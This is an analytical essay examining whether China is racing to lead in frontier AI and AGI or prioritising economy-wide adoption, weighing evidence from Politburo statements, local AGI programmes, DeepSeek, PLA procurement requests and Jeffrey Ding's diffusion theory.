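# Is China racing to lead in frontier AI, or choosing to be a close second?

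## What is being asked, and how Chinese AI policy is made

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Chinese government has treated AI as a strategic technology since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping has described AI as a way to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" (quoted in Zeng 2020, *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*). The founders of several Chinese companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). But Chinese developers have repeatedly released their best models months after American models of similar ability, and most government AI programmes concern factories, hospitals and offices. Analysts disagree about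 whether China is trying to lead and failing, or aiming at something else.

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has spoken of a system that can perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body of some two dozen officials, first used it in 2023. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, pointed out that a commentary in the *People's Daily* a couple of months later explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. A Chinese official who uses it may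 therefore mean only AI that can do many tasks, which need not match human ability.

### Four distinctions

Judging what China wants takes different evidence from judging what it can do. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI, and the debate left out capability. Both sides discussed Alibaba's promise to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its capital spending over the previous decade. The believer took this as proof of ambition. The sceptic compared the annual average, about $17.5 billion, with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. Spending less than a rival could reflect weak desire or a lack of money, so it is hard to separate intent from capability by looking at spending.

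The state and the firms may also want different things. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, says "Our destination is AGI", but that is evidence of DeepSeek's goals rather than the state's. ChinaTalk awarded its debate to the sceptic largely because it found no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon, regardless of what the founders believed.

Leading in frontier models is a narrower achievement than leading in AI as a whole. Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation in 2024 and American factories had 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, while American companies were ahead in cloud computing and chips. Which country leads in everyday use depends on the survey. Of the three CSIS compared, one found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, and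 another found the two regions nearly level, at 56 and 57 percent. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age people in China.

Second place by choice and second place by necessity are the hardest pair to tell apart. ChinaTalk's believer argued that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could buy the chips, which American export controls restrict. The sceptic replied that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, often underused clusters. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, took a position between the two in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, arguing that laboratories with fewer chips and less capital would be unwise to bet everything on scale, and that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths.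 That strategy is a choice, but a shortage of chips and capital shaped it, and it might change if the shortage ended.

The main answers on offer are these:

- The leadership view is that Beijing treats being first in AI, including AGI, as a core national goal. Williams (2025), then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a contest lasting decades in which neither country can afford to relent.
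- The diffusion view is that Beijing mainly wants AI in use across the economy and is not racing to AGI. A lag of some months at the frontier then costs it little.
- The close-second view is that Beijing deliberately prefers to follow the leader at a short distance. Others pay to prove a technology, and Chinese firms reproduce it quickly and more cheaply.
- The constraint view is that China would lead if it could, and follows because it lacks chips and capital. If supply improved, its conduct would change.

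### Who decides

The Politburo sets priorities, often in very few words. Its meeting of 30 July 2026 produced three phrases on AI, according to Yicai's *中共中央政治局会议：扎实推进“六张网”规划建设* (2026): carry out the AI+ initiative in depth, develop new forms of the intelligent economy, and improve AI governance. AI+ is the State Council's August 2025 programme to spread AI through industry, science, consumption and government. The Politburo also holds study sessions, at which an outside expert briefs the leadership. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explained in DigiChina's *Forum* that these sessions inform senior leaders and let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy.

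Two study sessions have dealt with AI, one in 2018 and one in April 2025. After the second, DigiChina, a Stanford project, asked specialists to interpret the state news agency's summary, and they reached very different conclusions. Triolo read it as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing thinks it can win through adoption, without racing to AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the summary mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and that the invited expert worked on computer vision, an older branch of the field. The sessions are good evidence that AI ranks high with the leadership, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership wants from it.

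Below the Politburo, the State Council issues the national plans. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023, sits alongside it. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) describes the commission based on scattered disclosures. Its chair is Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a trained engineer, rather than Xi. It seems to meet every quarter, with an office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, and it reviews research spending and approves national "megaprojects" such as one for deep-earth mining.

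If the leadership had ordered a state AGI project, it would probably be under this commission. Goodrich found almost no public reference connecting the commission with AI or semiconductors, though he thought it was almost certainly working on both in private. The absence of an announced project is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in a more open system. Still, a very large cluster of chips would be difficult to hide, and Transformer reported no concerted government move to centralise compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Ding has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", though ChinaTalk's believer dismissed this as diplomatic talk, which it may be.

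Several ministries compete for control of AI policy, and which one leads has changed with the leadership's confidence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The Ministry of Science and Technology led after 2017. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, took over and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* ranks it as arguably the most powerful ministry-level body under the State Council. A fourth body, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, handles AI in manufacturing.

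Private laboratories build most of the leading models and have some influence over the rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration drafted a regulation that would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars objected in print, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July version was less strict. The state also has strong means of restraining the laboratories. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that officials in Zhejiang province screen DeepSeek's would-be investors and that some of its staff have handed over their passports. These measures protect the company as an asset, but they do not show that anyone in government has told it what to build.

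Five developers matter most for judging intent. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group also in Hangzhou, publishes the Qwen family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Doubao, whose price it cut by 99 percent in May 2024. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Its open K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu and also in Beijing, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, according to Transformer.

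### How a slogan becomes many programmes

More than thirty provincial governments and many more cities stand between the central government and the companies. Zeng argues that Beijing deliberately keeps its slogans vague so local officials can fit their own interests under them. In 2015 and 2016, before the national AI plan existed, 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans of their own. Many of the later responses to Beijing were these old plans with a new label, which made them eligible for central support.

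Local officials have good reason to support the sectors Beijing has named. Visible results in those sectors win them promotion, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains, and they need those results before their term ends. Central funding often requires the province to contribute its own money. Local governments then copy and outbid one another. Many cities now issue compute vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting processing power to train a model. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use.

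Provinces have responded unevenly to Beijing's AI policies. Liaoning, in the industrial north-east, answered AI+ with a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027, centred on its two largest cities. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) counted more than 6,000 local policies that mentioned AI between 2017 and May 2023. It found that richer and politically stronger provinces moved faster, and that local governments put their own economies first and did not share Beijing's security aims. Some provinces back rival companies against each other, which *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) groups with the price wars and staff poaching between the firms.

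Beijing is uneasy about this. In October 2026 the party and the cabinet issued guidelines that warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. But the guidelines also called for breakthroughs in core AI technology and full implementation of AI+, so officials are still under the pressure that produces the rushes.

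Zeng's 2020 conclusion that geopolitics was largely irrelevant to how Chinese AI develops now looks too strong. Zeng was writing before the chip controls and ChatGPT, and the central government has since taken more control, for instance by routing computing demand from the coast to planned hubs in the west. The warning against inferring national strategy from local policy still holds. Hangzhou's bonus for factory software does not show that the national leadership has given up on the frontier, and the AGI initiatives announced by Beijing's city government, Anhui and Guangdong do not amount to a national AGI project.

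### Why the answer matters in Washington

The case for an American race to AGI depends on a claim about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, define it as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They identify four assumptions behind the case for it: AGI is feasible soon; it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

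The racers' logic can be expressed as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right about the second point, China's intentions are partly a response to American policy.

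Washington has mostly assumed that China is racing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. By then, though, the word "race" had partly changed meaning. The plan aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

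The AI companies had been pressing the theme for years. According to Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions in government funding; one official later decided it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and called for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy companies and data centres.

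"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said of Washington. The critics have a point about motive, but a self-interested claim can still be true, and this one should be judged on evidence from China. The critics are not entirely disinterested either. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Their better argument is that the AI+ text never mentions AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment adds that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that AI+ fits that pattern.

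Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, fears that describing AI development as a race could start one. Sacks came across a small example of this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life much harder for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

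## The case that AI leadership is a core national goal

Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest argument that Washington is right about China. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote it five weeks after the State Council issued AI+. Many commentators took that programme as a sign that Beijing cared little about AGI. Johnson thinks they misread it. He argues that the public documents, read together, clearly show that AGI is a top priority of the party's technology planners.

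### Two halves of one strategy

Johnson first argues that AI leadership has been a consistent goal. The 2017 plan listed theory for general AI among its research topics, and in 2018 and again in April 2025, Xi pressed the Politburo to seek breakthroughs. In between, local governments began to name AGI in their own programmes. In Johnson's view, AI+ then gave the goal milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

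Johnson then explains why the party would want both frontier research and wide deployment. Deployment soon brings growth and commercial value, which help the party justify its rule. Frontier breakthroughs take longer, but they give China advanced models that no foreign government can withhold, and they keep open the possibility of an AGI that the party controls. He treats the two as mutually reinforcing, so Beijing does not have to choose between them.

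The Chinese Communist Party uses the term "new national system" (新型举国体制) for mobilising state institutions, elite laboratories and companies behind chosen technologies. State bodies build computing centres, fund research programmes and competitions, and set the standards for evaluating models. The laboratories do the basic research, and firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) reports that nominally private companies must align with state priorities if they want state support.

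If this is right, a ministry's enthusiasm for AI in factories isn't evidence either way about whether the leadership also wants AGI, because a country pursuing both would show the same enthusiasm. The logic is sound, and it weakens any argument that infers directly from Beijing's talk about applications that Beijing is not racing. But Johnson still needs positive evidence that the leadership wants AGI, and when he presents it, he often reads more into a text than it contains.

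Johnson, for example, describes a June 2025 meeting at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology where officials told the industrial system to plan for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. He concludes that AGI had become a basic part of industrial strategy. But DeepSeek and Alibaba already offer general large models, and a ministry can want one in every factory without wanting a machine that matches people at all cognitive work. Johnson also says that AI+ "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation, although the text never uses the term, and that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI without naming it. He quotes Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, as a sign of what the party-state believes, but the quote is better evidence of what Alibaba believes.

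The claim that deployment and frontier research reinforce each other also depends on the supply of chips. A company with plenty can serve millions of users, learn from them and train its next model at the same time. A company that is short of chips has to divide them between serving users and training. Under export controls, deployment and research compete for the same hardware, and a government that wanted AGI first would at some point have to favour training over use. Johnson does not show that Beijing has made that choice.

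*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a looser role for the state, summed up in an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state supplies energy, data-centre hubs, protected demand for domestic chips and trained graduates, and firms then compete. Johnson describes many of the same policies, but his account implies that the state directs firms towards a goal it has chosen, while in Yu's the state can get world-class models without having decided how far firms should go. The known incentives fit Yu's account a little better, since Hangzhou rewards factory software more generously than open models.

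### A different road to AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), hold a version of the leadership view that relies more on what Chinese scientists write. Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) point to Chinese leaders' talk of a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which fits poorly with a preference for second place.

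The two dismiss doubts that 通用人工智能 means AGI. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Mercy Kuo, they said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they concluded. This is strong evidence of what researchers mean by the term, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo meant, which may have been only AI that can do many tasks.

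Their more original claim is that China may be heading for AGI by a route that American observers are not measuring. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad movement in Chinese research towards embodied AI, meaning systems that learn by acting in a physical or simulated environment through a robot, a vehicle or a virtual agent. The rationale is that a language model learns only from descriptions of the world, which leaves it prone to making things up and poor at handling space and time, whereas a machine that acts is corrected by the results of its actions, and a fleet of such machines can pool what each one learns. Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua University, has argued that embodiment will push AI to the level of AGI.

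The Chinese state has backed embodied AI at several levels. In October 2024 the National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems in stages, and the last stage, G5, is AGI. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the Government Work Report for the first time, and about ten provinces and cities followed. The party's Central Committee listed it among technologies to develop faster in October 2025. Hannas and colleagues conclude that influential Chinese scientists and policymakers "see no contradiction between practical AI applications and the pursuit of AGI", because they see putting AI into the physical economy as the way to reach AGI.

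If AGI comes through robots rather than larger language models, China's lag in language models is the wrong measure of its position in the race, and its two million factory robots are an asset. Each deployed robot also gathers data, which provides a mechanism for Johnson's claim about mutual reinforcement.

But a country that only wanted better robots would adopt nearly all the same policies. Hannas and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will just produce more useful machines. Almost all the people they quote to show the purpose of the research are scientists; the clearest exception is Wu Zhaohui, a former vice-minister of science. Scientists seeking state money have a reason to present robotics as the path to AGI, much as American laboratories had a reason to talk about China. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for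 MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Rebecca Arcesati also expects Beijing to bet heavily on robots and humanoids, but in her subtitle she predicts "a lot of hype".

### The state institutes and the local programmes

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the best single piece of institutional evidence. Beijing's city government set it up in 2020 with backing from the science and education ministries, and its partners are Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision specialist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's assignment is fundamental research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person, so "general" in its name means more than "able to do several tasks".

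*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) places it in one of China's two largest blocs of state-funded AGI research, with Peking and Tsinghua universities. The other bloc is the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university. Both blocs have projects in Wuhan, a large inland city. In 2021 the Academy's Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. In 2022 the Peking University group opened an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator", a society of simulated people.

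The table lists the main programmes, with any figures for money and computing power that Johnson and the two CSET studies report. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| Programme | What it covers | Money or compute reported |
|---|---|---|
| BIGAI (2020) | Basic research on general intelligent agents | None |
| Wuhan platform and simulator (2021–22) | AI services for local industry; a simulated society for testing policy | City's AI computing centre: 100 petaflops in 2021, 400 in 2024 |
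| Beijing city measures (May 2023) | Pooled compute, open training data, large-model research, embodied and brain-inspired routes to AGI | None |
| Anhui three-year plan (2023–25) | General AI development, including a contest with more than 300 teams | Subsidies of several million dollars for some projects that settled in the province |
| Inner Mongolia contest (December 2023) | Applications of general AI, with more than 120 companies | None |
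| Beijing embodied AI plan (February 2025) | Over 100 key technologies and some 10,000 robots | Target: an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) |
| Shanghai AGI tasks (April 2025) | Embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence | None |

Of these, Johnson considers Beijing's 2023 measures the most important, calling them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. They include platforms for evaluating AGI and support for research on large-model algorithms, but they also list medicine, finance, government services and self-driving cars as areas in which to apply the results. The Anhui and Inner Mongolia contests were for applications, as their titles show. Shanghai's programme is closer to research, though its first item is a computing facility for training humanoid robots on real tasks.

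Sceptics reply that the sums are small and the projects mostly applied, and they have a good case on the available figures. Anhui's prizes run to a few million dollars, while Alibaba alone has promised more than fifty billion. The 100 billion yuan in the Beijing plan is the size the city hopes the industry will reach, not a spending commitment. Wuhan's AI centre had 400 petaflops of computing power in 2024. Nvidia's H100, the main American training chip of 2023, delivers roughly one petaflop in the arithmetic normally used for training, so if both figures use the same measure, the centre had the power of about 400 H100s. The debate over China's ambitions at the time centred on clusters of 100,000 chips. Hannas and colleagues also give a projection of 30 exaflops (30,000 petaflops) for all of Wuhan's computing networks in 2025, but that total combines many centres with different owners and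 uses, including gene sequencing and defence.

BIGAI's supporters could answer that a modest budget is no sign of a modest aim. Zhu's motto is "small data, big tasks", and he believes that a machine needs values and a world to act in more than it needs ever more text. A laboratory following that approach will not ask for 100,000 chips. This answer defends the sincerity of the research but weakens the case that AI leadership is a core national goal. If China's state-funded AGI effort is largely a bet on unproven alternatives, then the state is hedging and has left the race in frontier models to private companies.

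The Wuhan simulator serves both city management and AGI research. Zhu told a forum in October 2024 that it would give early warnings, help to run very large cities and monitor the movement of people. Officials can want all of that without any interest in AGI. The researchers also expect their agents to grow more intelligent by interacting inside the simulation, which is why it counts as AGI research. The city funds both uses, and it is hard to tell from outside which one it meant to support.

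The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) states the sceptics' broader position that China's strategy puts long-term development goals first and that the story of an escalating race is misleading. Even so, several Chinese governments have funded and staffed research that openly aims at AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a "state-sponsored goal", which fairly describes the work at BIGAI, an institute backed by two national ministries. But if general AI were a core national goal, the central government would probably spend on it at roughly the scale of its chip or energy programmes, and the figures in the table are far lower.

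### The meetings with DeepSeek's founder

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whose stated aim is AGI, attended two meetings with China's leaders in early 2025. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, he spoke at a roundtable held by Premier Li Qiang (Hangzhou government, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable*, 2025). The invitation must have gone out earlier, so someone near the premier had noticed the company before most of the world had heard of it.

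The timing was more remarkable than the meeting itself, since premiers collect opinions on the draft Government Work Report each January, and Li had invited a range of experts and entrepreneurs. He held the next one on 19 January 2026 and invited Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax. According to People's Daily Online's *新年最初の総理座談会に上場直後のAI関連企業CEOが出席* (2026), Yan was the second head of a large-model company to attend, after Liang. The other eight speakers included the chairman of the state electricity grid, a hospital president and a world badminton champion. MiniMax is known for video generation and for an app in which users form emotional ties with virtual characters, so it would be an odd choice if Li wanted to discuss a race to AGI.

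Liang also attended Xi's meeting with business leaders on 17 February 2025. Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025) describes the subject as private enterprise and mentions neither AI nor AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that six executives spoke, including the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Liang was not one of the six. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, state television and Xinhua named only some of those present, but a social-media account belonging to the state broadcaster confirmed that Liang was there. Analysts mostly saw the meeting as a symbolic end to the government's long crackdown on technology companies.

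Both meetings show that the leadership values DeepSeek. They would be strong evidence that China is racing if they had led to chips, money or a national assignment for Liang. According to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he was still telling investors in July 2026 that AGI came before profit and that computing power was his biggest constraint.

### What the army is asking for

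A country might race for AGI because its military wants it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into three stages: mechanisation, which brought in modern machinery; informatisation, which connects forces through networks and data; and intelligentisation (智能化), which uses AI and related technologies to make decisions faster and operations more precise. The PLA is working on the last two at once. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised’ warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that the plan, adopted in March 2026, prioritises the shift to intelligentisation, emphasising AI, unmanned systems and networks.

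AI matters so much to the PLA because its doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by hitting the points that hold its forces together, such as sensors, communication links and command posts. To do that, the PLA has to gather data from many sources, find the weak points and strike them before they move. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found that Chinese defence writers see AI and other new technologies as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the American military, though many worry that the PLA is behind in fielding them.

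*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. PLA units asked for software to recognise faces and gaits, make and detect deepfakes, find ships and submarines, and jam satellite signals. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA values partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away.

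Most of this does not require the best general model. A system trained to recognise ships in radar images can outperform a far larger general model at that task while running on modest hardware. A unit that wants delivery within six months is buying something that exists or nearly does. When PLA units ask for language models, they ask for commercial ones. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, draft documents and compare images. A PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Moonshot's K3 has forty times as many parameters as that DeepSeek model.

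Some of the requests do seem consistent with demand for more generally capable models. A unit in Anhui wanted a training range for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack". An attacker with a more capable model may find a flaw that a weaker model misses, so being months behind is a direct disadvantage. Forecasting political crises, which other units asked for, is a similarly open-ended task. McFaul and Bresnick argue on these grounds that slowing China's frontier laboratories would also slow the PLA.

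That argument is persuasive, but it concerns what the PLA gains from the laboratories. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, are building China's most capable models, and the PLA adopts the results, several of which anyone can download. The older defence industry still gets the larger share of the work. Of the fifteen organisations that won the most AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, eleven were state-owned firms or defence research bodies, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. An army in this position needs good Chinese models that foreigners cannot cut off, but it has less need for those models to be the first in the world. As Probasco and colleagues point out, America's lead in frontier models does not mean its forces will put AI to better use.

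The exception would be an army that expected AGI to decide wars outright, since second place might then be worthless. The published requests include nothing on that scale, such as a major weapons programme or a large model of the PLA's own. But they are all unclassified, and a project of that kind would surely be secret.

### Could China be hiding a race?

A believer in the leadership view can point out that Beijing would have good reasons to keep quiet about an ambition to lead. American export controls rest on the fear that China will use advanced chips to overtake the United States, and an announced AGI project would strengthen the case for more controls. It would also spur American laboratories and their backers, and undercut the diplomatic message Xi delivered in person at the World AI Conference in July 2026, when he called for openness and urged countries to oppose "overstretching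 the national security concept" in AI (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). A government that wanted chips and foreign customers would therefore talk publicly about AI in hospitals and factories, whatever it was doing in private.

The party can also hide a good deal. The commission that would oversee such a project discloses very little. The University of California research institute IGCC (2025) describes a drive to integrate the most strategic parts of the civilian and military systems under tighter party command. The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are no longer online. Hannas and colleagues warn that a few analysts reading open Chinese sources get only a "fractional view" of the country's progress.

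This argument can be made to fit any evidence, because its supporters can take a city's announcement of an AGI programme as showing the goal and the central government's silence as showing concealment. But even perfect concealment would only make silence uninformative. It would not make silence evidence of a race. Suppose China would stay quiet 90 percent of the time if it were racing and all of the time if it were not. Someone who began at even odds should then lower the probability of a race from 50 to about 47 percent after hearing nothing. If China would always stay quiet while racing, the probability would stay at 50 percent.

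The idea of a secret AGI effort also fits poorly with the rest of the case. Johnson's evidence is public: an institute with AGI in its name, city plans, contests with hundreds of teams, and a chief executive's speech. A government determined to hide its interest in AGI would probably not have allowed all that. Someone who believes in a secret effort can answer that Beijing is hiding its scale, not its aim. That answer is reasonable and can be checked, because large clusters are hard to hide, and if the state were secretly building one, private laboratories should be losing chips and staff to undisclosed projects.

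Johnson's view can also be tested against his own forecast that Beijing would set more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability, and launch new national programmes built around large models. A funded central government target for model capability would be much stronger evidence for his view than another city plan with AGI in the title. If several years of plans set targets only for adoption, it would become hard to keep attributing the lack of capability targets to secrecy.

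## The case that China is after widespread use rather than AGI

The central government's numerical targets for AI, set in the AI+ programme of August 2025, are for adoption. Several analysts take this as the clearest sign of what Beijing wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke make the case most directly, writing in The Wire China that China is "not presently racing towards AGI" and that the actual race is between American companies.

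According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and think today's models are a promising step but probably won't get there. The top leaders have never made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they would want it. They want an economy that no longer depends on cheap exports, and hope that AI in firms of every size will help create one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite the government's response after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that, in their view, matched the Western frontier. The government pushed adoption harder but made no large investment in an AGI project.

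Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, notes that Chinese founders talk about AGI constantly while Chinese officials hardly mention it. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) offers three explanations. First, officials are unsure that current methods lead to AGI, so their documents set dates for adoption but not for a leap in capability. Second, they do not assume that the first country to reach AGI would keep a decisive lead. Third, they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which matters for its effects on everything else, and Chan observes that "nobody 'won' the internet." AI+ closely resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme that pushed the internet into industry and public services.

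Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, apparently also by Chan, describes Chinese companies as racing in efficiency, adoption and physical integration, meaning AI built into cars, phones and robots. For example, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates other apps to order food or book tickets, though it has had trouble getting access to WeChat. The article attributes these choices partly to policy and partly to necessity, because Chinese firms cannot match the $650 billion of AI spending that America's four largest cloud companies have announced for 2026. It therefore only partly supports the view that China is after widespread use rather than AGI, since the firms may have entered these races because they could not afford the race to AGI.

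Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warns in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* that the United States could end up "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He and the technology analyst Selina Xu have argued that China is already pulling ahead in robots and other physical AI. Schmidt and Xu (2026) report in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future* that China accounted for over 80 percent of the humanoid robots installed worldwide in 2025, which suggests that its aims are not modest.

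The same few people wrote most of these articles, so the agreement is a little less broad than the number of articles suggests. None of the writers claims to know what China's leaders think in private. Xu acknowledged this on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, before arguing from policy and from what companies do.

### Why the inventor may not gain most

The theory behind the diffusion view comes largely from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, finds uses in nearly every industry, and pays off fully only after firms reorganise their work around it, which takes decades. Most of the economic gain comes from the many firms that use the technology rather than the few that invented it. A country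 with plenty of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology may therefore gain more than one with a few brilliant laboratories.

A country with a slightly older model can gain more from AI than the country with the best one if its firms use AI more widely. Suppose the best model raises a firm's output by 10 percent and the older one raises it by 8 percent. If firms producing 30 percent of one country's output use the best model, national output rises by 3 percent. If firms producing 60 percent of another country's output use the older model, that country's output rises by 4.8 percent.

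Ding's historical cases follow this pattern. Germany led in much of the new chemistry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American firms used computers more widely.

The theory assumes that a follower can get the technology fairly soon and fairly cheaply. If the first country to build AGI could use it to gain a permanent lead, adoption rates would not matter much. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, rejects that possibility. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and argues that AI models are quickly becoming commodities.

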